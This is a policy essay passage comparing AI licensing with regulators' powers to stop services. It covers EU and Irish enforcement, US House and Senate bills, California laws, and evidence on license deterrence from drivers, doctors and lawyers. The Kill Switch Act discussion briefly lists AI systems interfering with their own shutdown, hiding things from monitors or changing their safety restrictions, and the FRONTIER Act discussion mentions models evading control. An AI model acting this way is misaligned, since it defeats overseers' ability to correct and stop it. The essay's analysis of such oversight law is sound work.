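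Licensing has also excluded people for reasons unrelated to skill. According to one history that Guha and colleagues cite, license requirements in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, together with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in those fields. That is a reason to distrust vague criteria, such as the "character and general fitness" that New York's bill would require of applicants.

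### Speech and open models

A chatbot produces text, and Americans don't need a license to publish text, even a medical handbook. U.S. courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government checks speech before anyone has heard it, and a license to operate a chatbot looks much like that. An official who could suspend a popular assistant could also quietly pressure its owner over what it tells people about the government.

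*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines this argument as it applies to model licensing and concludes that the First Amendment may protect models or their outputs to some degree but does not rule out regulation. Administrative law and due process also constrain a licensing scheme. The government would need to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because that interest determines what procedure the developer can demand before losing it.

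The strength of the speech objection to licensing deployers depends largely on the service. The objection is fairly weak against a license for a chatbot that gives personal medical advice, such as recommending doses, because states already license doctors and lawyers, whose work consists largely of talking to clients. It is serious against Jayapal's charter for every AI company, which would also cover general conversation, where licensing has no precedent.

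Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also object that volunteers and university groups that publish such models have no revenue to pay for audits. Openness also helps safety because outsiders can look for faults, and both Guha and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor note that computer security has long benefited from this. A deployer's license could exempt publication and cover only companies that run a model for the public. New York's bill goes further and would punish operators for letting code spread. It is unclear whether a regulator could enforce any of these rules once copies of a model have spread.

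### The cost of waiting

Sacks predicts that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that issue driver's licenses, would leave models in long queues while China went ahead. The success of Kimi K3 is poor evidence for that, because the United States had no licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the section on frontier models in a June 2026 executive order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. A deployer's license would also apply to an American company running a Chinese model.

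Licensing delays do harm even when there is no foreign rival. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a hypothetical city, and driverless cars could do half the driving with a fifth as many deaths per mile. Deaths would fall to 60 a year, so each year spent waiting for a permit would mean 40 more deaths. Nobody can identify those 40 people, but when an approved car kills a pedestrian, reporters name both the victim and the regulator. Officials therefore have a reason to wait longer than they should.

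The calculation depends on the cars' death rate per mile, which the review is supposed to determine. If the cars killed twice as many people per mile as human drivers do, deaths in the same city would rise to 150. Still, the argument shows that a regulator should count the harm of refusal, and that permitting a small fleet can be better than either a ban or full approval. A medical chatbot raises the same issue for people who can't get a doctor's appointment.

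Companies can still face restrictions without a licensing system. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that some AI executives began asking for a formal framework after the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic in 2026. They had found improvised restrictions worse than predictable ones.

### Courts and existing law instead

Opponents of licensing would mostly let companies launch and make them pay for the harm they cause. In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline them. Constantin notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that from December 9 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person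 will have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

Liability has advantages over licensing. Companies don't have to wait for approval, officials don't have to predict every future use, and the company, which knows its own system best, decides which precautions are worth the money. Liability also applies however often the model changes. But Europe is a poor example of choosing liability instead of approval, because the AI Act also requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Sacks's worry that approval would displace lawsuits is a reason to write the statute so that holding a license is no defense in court.

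Opponents would leave much of the remaining regulation to existing sector law. A lender that discriminates breaks lending law whether or not it used a model to make the decision, and the FDA already reviews AI devices. The Stanford brief would add mandatory reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, so that officials could learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff. These additions make the opponents' program considerably stronger than leaving matters to the courts.

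The case against licensing is weakest where the victim cannot see what happened. The man with chest pain in the Larkfield example would know that a chatbot had told him to rest, but not that the company had switched off its emergency filter, which is recorded only in its logs. A court can order Larkfield to produce the logs, but he first has to suspect the chatbot, find a lawyer and persuade a judge that earlier treatment would have helped.

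Lawsuits also often miss small, scattered losses. If a financial assistant costs 200,000 customers $30 each, the total is $6 million, but hardly anyone has a reason to sue alone. A class action can combine the claims once somebody notices the pattern. Sector law also has gaps, because some services, such as companion chatbots, belong to no sector.

Incident reports and audits would reveal more of these cases, but they would not enable an operator with few assets to pay for the harm. A penalty for past harm also leaves the service running unless someone has the authority to close it. If an auditor finds that a chatbot is recommending dangerous doses, someone needs to be able to shut it down promptly, well before a court awards damages to the first patient.

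## The case for stopping powers without a license

Under the third position, any company may start a service, and an authority may later order it to repair the service, narrow it or shut it down. Governments already treat most consumer goods this way. Nobody needs a license to sell toasters, but an inspector who finds that a toaster model catches fire can have it taken off the shelves.

Few laws give anyone the power to stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None of the forty fully settles who coordinates a stop, what evidence the company must preserve, or when the service may resume.

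Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The models' guesses about what could have prevented an accident are rough, and reported incidents are not a random sample. Still, the pattern suggests that legal authority would help most with chatbots, scoring tools and similar services, which most deployers run.

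### The European Union's procedure

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed ladder for systems already in use, although it also requires some checks before sale. Article 79 gives the main role to national "market surveillance authorities", which proceed in steps:

1. An authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it against the Act's requirements.
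2. If the system breaks them, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator gets 15 working days at most.
3. If the operator does too little, the authority itself restricts or prohibits the system in its country, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If one does object, the Commission has six months to decide.

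Withdrawal stops the supply to new customers. Recall also covers systems that customers already have, and for a chatbot on the company's own servers it means switching the chatbot off. "Operator" includes deployers as well as providers, so an authority can send its order to a bank that uses AI software as well as to the firm that sold it. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

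The Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It may then request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The process can begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider offers commitments that the Commission can make binding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

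Much of this power has few duties to enforce yet. The bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. Companies must now tell people when they are talking to a machine. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission asked for more time because the technical standards were late. Under a postponement agreed in 2026, they will start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

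An authority that suspects a problem with a credit-scoring tool can evaluate it today, but has few requirements to evaluate it against. It may have to rely on other law, as Italy's data protection authority did with Replika.

### How Ireland would enforce it

Each member state has to decide which officials do this work. *Ireland Publishes Blueprint for National AI Enforcement*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the government's outline for a Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill. Ireland would use thirteen existing authorities, and a new AI Office would coordinate them and lend them technical experts. The Central Bank would supervise AI in finance, and the Workplace Relations Commission would supervise it in employment. The Health Service Executive would police some uses in emergency triage and essential health services, which is awkward because it also runs public health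 services.

Suppose a Dublin recruiter screens résumés with a tool that its vendor has classified as not high-risk, and the Workplace Relations Commission doubts the classification. The Commission could demand the documentation, inspect without warning, and obtain the software under a cover identity to test it. It could get access to source code only as a last resort, and the outline leaves unclear whether "source code" includes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. If a formal evaluation showed that the tool was high-risk, the vendor and the recruiter, who had relied on the vendor's classification, would both take on the corresponding duties. Under a license, an official would have settled the classification before the recruiter screened anyone.

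The Commission could also require the vendor to restrict online access. Fines would take longer because the authority would have to send a notice of suspected non-compliance and wait for a written reply, an independent adjudicator would have to hear the case, and the High Court would have to confirm the penalty before it took effect. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry the same ceiling as for general-purpose models, so a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million. The ceiling rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices and falls to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities.

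### Two House bills

The United States has nothing comparable. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law even guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. House members introduced two bills on the subject in July 2026, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
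|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Who must obey | Companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from an AI system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Necessary finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
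| How long the order lasts | No fixed limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Hearing before the department, then a federal district court |
| Highest civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act would first require a covered company to have the technical ability to stop its model, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. The department would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Most sanction ladders lack this last option, which could spare users a complete loss of service.

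The bill allows orders only after an incident. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Other kinds count even without victims, such as when a system interferes with its own shutdown, hides something from a monitor or changes its safety restrictions without permission. The bill mentions a "credible risk" when it describes the milder options, but only as part of what companies must be technically able to do.

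Larkfield, the hypothetical company with the medical chatbot, would meet none of these criteria. Its revenue is too low, its victim survived, and its own staff switched off the emergency filter.

A company has 48 hours to petition against an order, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify what a company must do to get its service back, an omission Perez found throughout the field.

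The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order before any harm occurs, after finding that a model could soon contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading control. The order could be limited to some users, some uses or deployment without a particular safeguard, and it would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

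Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to correct the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days unless a final order replaced it, and the final order would lapse after another 90. A model could therefore be offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Courts could review a final order, but they could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims.

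The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection from improvised orders like the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

An ordinary deployer's failures would rarely reach these thresholds. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that, with frontier companies, the government would "see a lot" but could act only on large events. For example, a company would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had yet been harmed, but an emergency order would require the prospect of a catastrophe.

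The bill would license auditors rather than developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization." According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The department would have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice.

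A stopping power also needs expert staff, so the staffing objection to licensing applies to it too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's duties, including licensing auditors, reviewing incident reports, updating thresholds, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders. However, the office would deal with a handful of frontier developers rather than thousands of deployers.

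### The Senate draft and Amodei's outline

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report from September, when the senators had published no text. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how far this power would extend or who would run the safety tests.

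Semafor reported that this was the only bill with a chance before 2027. According to a Punchbowl report in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, the talks later ran into trouble, partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power." A power to block a release is close to product approval because it works before the public has used the model, but a company could still release its model if the government did nothing.

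Anthropic does accept that the government should have some power to stop deployments. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's June framework proposed testing modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. The evaluator in OpenAI's rival proposal could not block anything. When Anthropic contested the June export controls, it said such a power should belong to a statutory process "grounded in technical facts."

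*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) offered Congress principles for legislation, including government power to block training or releases. The mandatory risk assessments and outside audits would presumably supply the evidence for an order. Congress would still have to name the agency, define the finding it must make, and provide for appeals.

Amodei also wants a legal waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. A waiting period delays the company without requiring an official to prove a danger. However, it applies to building models and would not address a deployer's faulty chatbot.

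### Private stopping powers

A legislature can also have companies police each other. California's Senate Bill 942, a transparency law that took effect in August 2026, requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to preserve the marking.

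Suppose an advertising agency licenses an image generator and removes the mark. Once the provider finds out, it has 96 hours to revoke the agency's license, and the agency must then stop using the system. A provider that misses the deadline faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The license is a contractual right to use one provider's software, so the agency could still sign up with a competitor.

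A cutoff by the provider is faster than any of the government procedures because the provider already controls access and no official has to hold a hearing. But the law provides only one level of sanction and no way for an agency that repairs the fault to regain access. The duty also applies only if the provider knows of the fault, so the provider has little reason to look closely at a good customer. According to ArcaMax, a draft House bill in June would have overridden the part of the law on marking content.

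Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813, introduced in California in 2025, offered AI developers legal protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage if they voluntarily had their models and applications certified. The state attorney general would designate private bodies to do the certifying. If a body withdrew a certificate, the developer would lose the protection but could keep operating. That threat is mild for a company that expects few lawsuits but could be severe for one whose product might injure thousands. However, the same protection would leave injured people with less chance of compensation.

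The *FRONTIER Act* would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits but leave developers liable. If a catastrophe followed an auditor's assessment, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing proof of willful misconduct. Losing the license would then be the main thing an auditor had to fear.

### The burden of proof, silence and routine information

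Supporters of licensing reply that all these powers put the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas a license would put it on the company. At a FRONTIER hearing, for example, the government must show that adequate evidence supports its order.

A legislature can shift part of that burden to the company by keeping a stopped service closed until the company proves it has fixed the fault. The EU already makes providers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation that the AI Office can demand, and it will require similar documentation for high-risk systems. The regulator would still have to find the first fault itself.

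Legislators can also decide what happens when the regulator does nothing, whether or not they require a license. If Homeland Security ignores a petition under the Kill Switch Act, the shutdown continues. If the Commerce Department misses its deadline under the FRONTIER Act, the order lapses. The European Commission explains that a company's plan to test a high-risk system on the public takes effect by "tacit approval" if the authority has not answered in 30 days. Even New York's licensing bill normally treats silence as consent when an operator wants to change its system.

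The choice between requiring a license and relying on a power to stop services matters most on a service's first day. Suppose 1,000 companies want to launch, the regulator can examine 200 a year, and one service in twenty is dangerous. Under a strict license, 800 companies are still waiting after a year, 760 of them with harmless services. If the regulator only has the power to stop services, those 800 are running unexamined, and 40 of them are dangerous. The long wait is probably worse if the services write payment reminders, but the 40 dangerous services may well be worse if they recommend drug doses.

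Registration and reporting duties would improve those odds by helping the regulator know where to look. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large frontier developers and require incident reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular public risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. But these duties apply to developers, so a regulator that reads every report may still not know about a clinic's chatbot. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to impose similar duties on deployers.

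A stopping power becomes a license if enough requirements are added to it, because a company that must prove its service is safe and wait for an answer before opening needs permission to open. This can also happen without a statute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system. In October the administration had not yet published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

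## Whether the threat of losing a license deters misconduct

An operator that cares only about money will break a rule when it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a penalty deters when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a deployer makes a profit of $10 million a year from a licensed chatbot. It could save $200,000 by skipping some safety tests that the license requires, and it estimates a 5% chance of being caught. A 30-day suspension would cost about $833,000 in profit, so the expected cost is about $42,000 and skipping the tests is still profitable. Revocation would take away the profit from all future years. An investor who wants a 10% return would pay $100 million for an income of $10 million a year, so the license is worth about $100 million and the expected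 cost of revocation is $5 million.

| Sanction | Cost if the regulator imposes it | Expected cost at a 5% chance of detection | Chance of detection at which it starts to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $50,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 | Never, because the fine is smaller than the gain |
| 30-day suspension | $833,000 | $42,000 | 24% |
| Revocation, with a new license after six months | $7 million | $350,000 | 2.9% |
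| Permanent revocation | $100 million | $5 million | 0.2% |

The third row assumes that the company loses six months' profit and spends $2 million on its new application.

Like a tenant's deposit, the license is an asset that the company forfeits if it misbehaves. Sawicki (2010) explains in *Character, Competence, and the Principles of Medical Discipline* that American courts also treat a professional license as a kind of property, which is why a board has to follow a fair procedure before taking it away.

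A large enough fine would also deter this deployer. A fine of $15 million, roughly the European Union's ceiling for many breaches by larger companies, would have an expected cost of $750,000. Revocation deters less when a license is worth little. If a start-up is six months from bankruptcy and its license is worth $1 million, the expected cost of revocation is $50,000, and the start-up will skip the tests.

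The figure for suspension assumes every customer comes back. If a little over 3% of the business left for good, the suspension would cost more than $4 million, which is enough to deter the violation. The figures for revocation assume the regulator would carry out the threat. If the company thinks the regulator revokes the license in only one of 30 detected cases and lets the others off, the expected cost of permanent revocation falls to about $167,000 and the violation pays again. If the company could get a new license after six months, the regulator would have to revoke in more than half of detected cases to deter the violation.

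Few AI companies have held licenses long enough to show whether the threat of losing one deters misconduct, so most of the evidence comes from licensed individuals. This evidence is hard to interpret because the people who receive sanctions differ from everyone else to begin with. A careless doctor, for example, is more likely both to be disciplined and to make mistakes afterwards, so a high rate of repeat offenses doesn't prove that the first sanction failed. Some sanctioned people may also have stopped practicing, which means a low rate doesn't prove that the sanction deterred them.

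### Drivers

Drivers provide the clearest evidence of deterrence, because governments introduced penalty points on known dates and researchers could count crashes before and after. Each offense adds points to a driver's record, or deducts them from an opening balance, and at a set limit the driver temporarily loses the license. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) describe this as a system of warnings combined with enforcement against repeat offenders. In *Point-record driving licence and road safety*, Bourgeon and Picard (2007) present an economic model in which losing the license takes dangerous drivers off the road and the threat of losing it deters most of the others. They also examine whether drivers should be able to redeem points, how points and fines complement each other, and whether very serious offenses should cost a driver the license immediately.

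In *Driving licenses based on points systems*, Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012) combined the results of 26 studies from 11 countries. After a points system began, accidents, deaths and injuries fell by 15 to 20% on average, and violations and risky driving fell by around 30%. The effect lasted about 16 months. They write that it never lasted more than two years, but their sample includes a Spanish study in which deaths stayed lower until the data ended in 2009, three years after the system began.

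Most of the early fall in road deaths must be due to deterrence. Deaths in the Czech Republic were about 30% lower in the first three months, when few drivers can have lost a license because they all start with a clean record. An earlier study by Benedettini and Nicita found that driving in Italy improved before the law took effect, when the points had only been reported in the news. Selection is not much of a problem for these results because they cover everyone on the road, not only drivers who had received points.

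Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño attribute the fading effect to weak enforcement. Italy and Spain, where the effects lasted longest, had run large publicity campaigns. A plausible explanation is that publicity made drivers overestimate the chance of getting caught, and that they lowered their estimate after a year of speeding without consequences. In the formula, this would mean that the penalty stayed the same while the believed chance of detection fell. In Al Ain, in the United Arab Emirates, where traffic monitoring was poor, points made no significant difference to speeding in the first three months.

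These averages are probably somewhat too high. The smaller and less precise studies gave lopsided results, which suggests that null findings went unpublished, though formal tests did not detect publication bias. Some countries also introduced speed cameras or stricter alcohol limits along with the points. And the sample includes a Quebec study by Dionne and colleagues, in which violations fell by 15% after a public insurer began charging more to drivers with points. Quebec had already had a points license for 14 years, so that fall was a response to the higher charges. But the study also found that drivers became more careful as they accumulated points and came closer to losing their license.

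In an Ontario study in the sample, Redelmeier and colleagues addressed selection directly by comparing each driver with the same driver at another time. The risk of a fatal crash was about 35% lower in the month after a traffic conviction, but the effect had disappeared after two months. A conviction can bring a fine as well as points, so fear of losing the license may explain only part of the result.

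Evidence of incapacitation, meaning that suspensions prevent crashes by keeping the worst drivers off the road, is harder to find. Removing these drivers ought to help, since researchers in the Australian state of Victoria could predict crashes better once they knew a driver's earlier offenses. But suspended drivers often still have a car. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño list driving without a valid license and hit-and-run crashes among the side effects of points systems, though they give no figure for how common either is. They also describe a black market in which people who rarely drive are paid to take the blame for someone else's offense.

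### Doctors

Losing a license can end a doctor's career, but the chance of losing one is small. According to Sawicki, state medical boards discipline fewer than one doctor in 200 each year. Liu and Hyman (2021), in *Physician Licensing and Discipline*, found that 1.2% of the doctors in Indiana's licensing data from 1972 to 2015 had ever faced discipline.

Medical boards seem to discipline only a small share of bad doctors, though low numbers of sanctions could also mean that nearly all doctors behave well. Sawicki cites an old estimate by Robert Derbyshire that 5% of American doctors were incompetent or unscrupulous, at a time when boards reported disciplining 0.14% of doctors a year. If both figures were right and boards sanctioned only bad doctors, such a doctor had less than a 3% chance of being disciplined in a given year. The 5% is only an estimate, but better data from hospitals also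 suggest that discipline is unlikely.

Levine, Oshel and Wolfe's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to practice there between 1990 and 2009. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians Reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank for Sexual Misconduct* covers 2003 to 2013 and includes doctors whose sexual misconduct had led to a hospital sanction or a malpractice payment. Boards had not disciplined two-thirds of those doctors for that misconduct.

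The chance of a sanction depends on both the chance that someone detects a violation and the chance that the regulator then acts on it. If a violation has a 5% chance of being detected and the regulator acts on 45% of detected violations, the chance of a sanction is about 2.3%.

A doctor's chance of being disciplined depends heavily on the state where the doctor works. Gavin's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* describes a study by John Harris and Elena Byhoff of board actions from 2010 to 2014. Boards took 7.93 actions a year per 1,000 doctors in Delaware and 2.13 in Massachusetts. Serious actions, such as suspensions and revocations, ranged from 2.71 per 1,000 in Delaware to 0.64 in New York.

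Boards also differ widely in how severely they punish similar violations, according to a 2007 study by Grant and Alfred that California Healthline summarizes in *Doctors and Nurses*. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2024) compared one American state with the United Kingdom and found harsher outcomes in the UK. They consider the harsher outcomes more appropriate and would like American boards to follow the British model, with more legal expertise, more guidance on decisions and more members from outside the profession.

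Even differences this large can't show whether doctors in Delaware behave better than doctors in New York, as they should if strict boards deter misconduct. The figures count punishments, and nobody has a separate count of the misconduct. A strict board whose doctors behave well could report the same rate as a lenient board whose doctors behave badly.

Arnhart, Wenghofer and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Discipline*, tracked a national sample of 4,061 doctors who first received discipline, such as probation or a restricted license, between 2011 and 2015. Within five years, 35% were sanctioned again. At the average national rate that Gavin reports, 3.75 actions per 1,000 doctors a year, fewer than 2% of all doctors would be sanctioned in five years. The previously disciplined doctors were therefore at least 18 times as likely to be sanctioned as the average doctor.

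Selection could explain all of that difference. The first sanction may even have worked well, and half of the sanctioned doctors would have offended again without it. To find out, a researcher would need to compare them with similar doctors who did similar things but escaped punishment, and those doctors do not appear in a disciplinary database.

Arnhart and colleagues could compare kinds of sanction because boards had ordered 36% of the doctors to take remedial courses. About 27% of those doctors received another sanction, compared with about 40% of the rest. After adjustment for several characteristics, the odds of another sanction were 40% lower for doctors who took courses. That would be a large effect for a cheap measure, and courses do not work through fear of losing a license. But boards probably order courses for doctors they think a course will help, so selection may also explain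 part of the difference.

Grant and Alfred put the share of repeat offenders among severely sanctioned doctors at about 20%. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) reports a far lower rate in Washington State, where the medical commission disciplined 975 physicians and physician assistants between 2008 and 2020 and disciplined 6.8% of them again. The rates are hard to compare because Washington's figure includes informal settlements over minor matters, and a doctor first disciplined in 2019 had little time to offend again before the count ended.

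In the Washington study, 48% of repeat sanctions were for failing to comply with an earlier order. Doctors on probation have more rules to break than other doctors and someone checking on them, so some "repeat offenses" result from the sanction itself. Clinicians sanctioned more than once had drawn an average of 3.2 complaints before their first sanction, which came 7.3 years after a complaint, presumably the earliest.

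Delay weakens the threat. For the deployer with the $100 million license, losing it in 7.3 years costs about $50 million today at the same 10% discount rate, and the company keeps its profits in the meantime. The Washington commission also rarely used revocation, its heaviest sanction. Among the clinicians it disciplined more than once, 71.5% of the sanctions were reprimands and 7.5% were revocations. A 7.5% chance of permanent revocation after detection would still be just enough to deter the deployer in the example, but it would be far too low if the company could get a new license in six months.

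### Financial advisers and lawyers

The best-known study of financial advisers, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016), is mostly about people who lost their jobs but kept their right to work. It uses records on all American advisers from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders.

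About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. In an early draft, Egan and colleagues reported that 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs were working in financial services again within a year. Out of 100 advisers with misconduct, then, about 50 lost their jobs and 22 of them returned within a year. If the other 50 stayed where they were, only about 28 were out of the industry a year later. Firing these advisers was meant to keep them from further misconduct, but other employers undid much of that effect by hiring them. Taking away their licenses would have prevented the rehiring, at least in jobs that require a license.

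Financial advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. This is at least partly because advisers who had already offended were more prone to misconduct to begin with, and it may also reflect where they worked. More than 15% of advisers at some of the largest firms had misconduct records, and Egan and colleagues found that firms with persistent misconduct coexist with firms that have clean records. Disciplinary records are public, but PLANADVISER notes that unsophisticated investors don't know the records exist, so firms with persistent misconduct can keep finding customers.

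*Hiding Lawyer Misconduct* (Rozema, 2025) found that removing lawyers' disciplinary records from public view did not make them more likely to offend. From 2007 Florida posted these records on lawyers' official online profiles and removed them automatically after ten years. Lawyers whose records had been removed were ten times as likely to offend afterwards as lawyers who had never had one, but Rozema used the way the policy came into force to isolate the effect of removal and showed that it did not cause the difference. Comparing these two groups also leaves out the 35% of disciplined lawyers whom Florida had disbarred before they qualified for removal, so disbarment had already stopped many of the worst offenders from practising.

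Sanctions can also push people toward workplaces with less oversight. In *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market*, Rozema (2024) matched disciplinary records to employment data for 672,000 American lawyers. Disciplined lawyers were more likely than similar lawyers without a disciplinary record to end up in firms with limited oversight. A chatbot company that loses its hospital customers after a suspension might likewise sell to small clinics that never ask about its record.

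### From a person's career to a company's license

The threat of losing a license could deter companies better than it deters doctors. Drug diversion, substance abuse and sexual misconduct made up 60% of the disciplinary actions that Liu and Hyman counted in Indiana, and an addicted doctor does not weigh the chances of being punished. A company that skips a safety test to save $200,000 has quite possibly calculated the saving. In that respect it is more like an ordinary speeding driver, who responds to the threat of losing a license as long as the threat seems real.

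The employee who weighs the gains from misconduct against the risk of losing the license doesn't own the license. Suppose a product manager who plans to change jobs within two years would get a $40,000 bonus for making a chatbot faster, and doing so means breaking the license terms. If the regulator revoked the license, the manager might lose half a year's salary, say $100,000. At a 5% chance of detection, the manager's expected loss is $5,000, far less than the bonus. The owners have a strong reason to stop the manager, but they have to notice the misconduct first. A doctor who cuts a corner, by contrast, risks their own license. A regulator could narrow this gap by naming accountable individuals in the company's license, as the Solicitors Regulation Authority did with Garfield.

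Companies also break rules without knowing it. Larkfield's first fault, the missing question about a child's weight, was an oversight, but its owners or managers chose to switch off the emergency filter. The threat of losing the license can reduce oversights only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to pay for testing. The evidence on remedial courses for doctors is encouraging because it suggests that some violations come from not knowing how to do better.

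Sawicki also points out that medical boards often discipline doctors for tax fraud, drunk driving or other conduct with little connection to patients. A Nevada board, for example, acted against a chiropractor who had been convicted of involuntary manslaughter after shoving a man at a car wash. These cases are easier to bring because the doctor has already been convicted, whereas proving incompetence takes experts and time. An AI regulator could easily fall into the same pattern by pursuing late reports, which are simple to prove. New York's bill makes a missed report grounds for revocation, so the regulator could appear active while companies learned to file on time and changed nothing else.

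The deterrent effect of a new AI license would probably fade, much as the effect of penalty points does. News coverage alone would probably make companies careful for a year or so. After that, their caution would depend on how often the regulator inspected companies and what it did afterward. Spending money on frequent unannounced tests would therefore probably deter more misconduct than raising the maximum penalty. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 25% makes even the 30-day suspension a deterrent.

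Revoking a license should stop a company whose service runs on its own servers more completely than it stops a driver who still has a car, provided that the company can't reopen under another name. But regulators may be less willing to revoke a company's license. When a medical board revokes a license, one doctor's patients have to find another doctor, while 400,000 people used Larkfield. If companies believe that no regulator would inconvenience that many people, even a large penalty will deter them little, because they'll see almost no chance of it being imposed. The biggest companies have the most reason to expect that they'll keep their licenses.

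### Data that would settle the question for AI deployers

To find out whether the threat of losing a license deters misconduct, a regulator would first need to measure violations separately from punishments, which medical boards have never managed to do. For chatbots, a regulator could have testers pose as customers and send the same few hundred questions to every licensed service each month, whether or not the company was under suspicion, and record how many answers broke the rules.

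With those results, researchers could separate deterrence, incapacitation and selection. To measure deterrence, the regulator could choose companies at random, tell them they will be inspected often, and see whether their chatbots' answers improve more than those of other companies. It could also look at competitors after a published suspension, since they have lost nothing and can only be responding to the threat. To measure incapacitation, it would have to find out what the suspended company's customers used instead, because switching to a worse chatbot would cancel the benefit. Selection is less of a problem if the rules include a numerical limit, because a company that just exceeds the limit and loses its license for a month is much like one that just stays under it.

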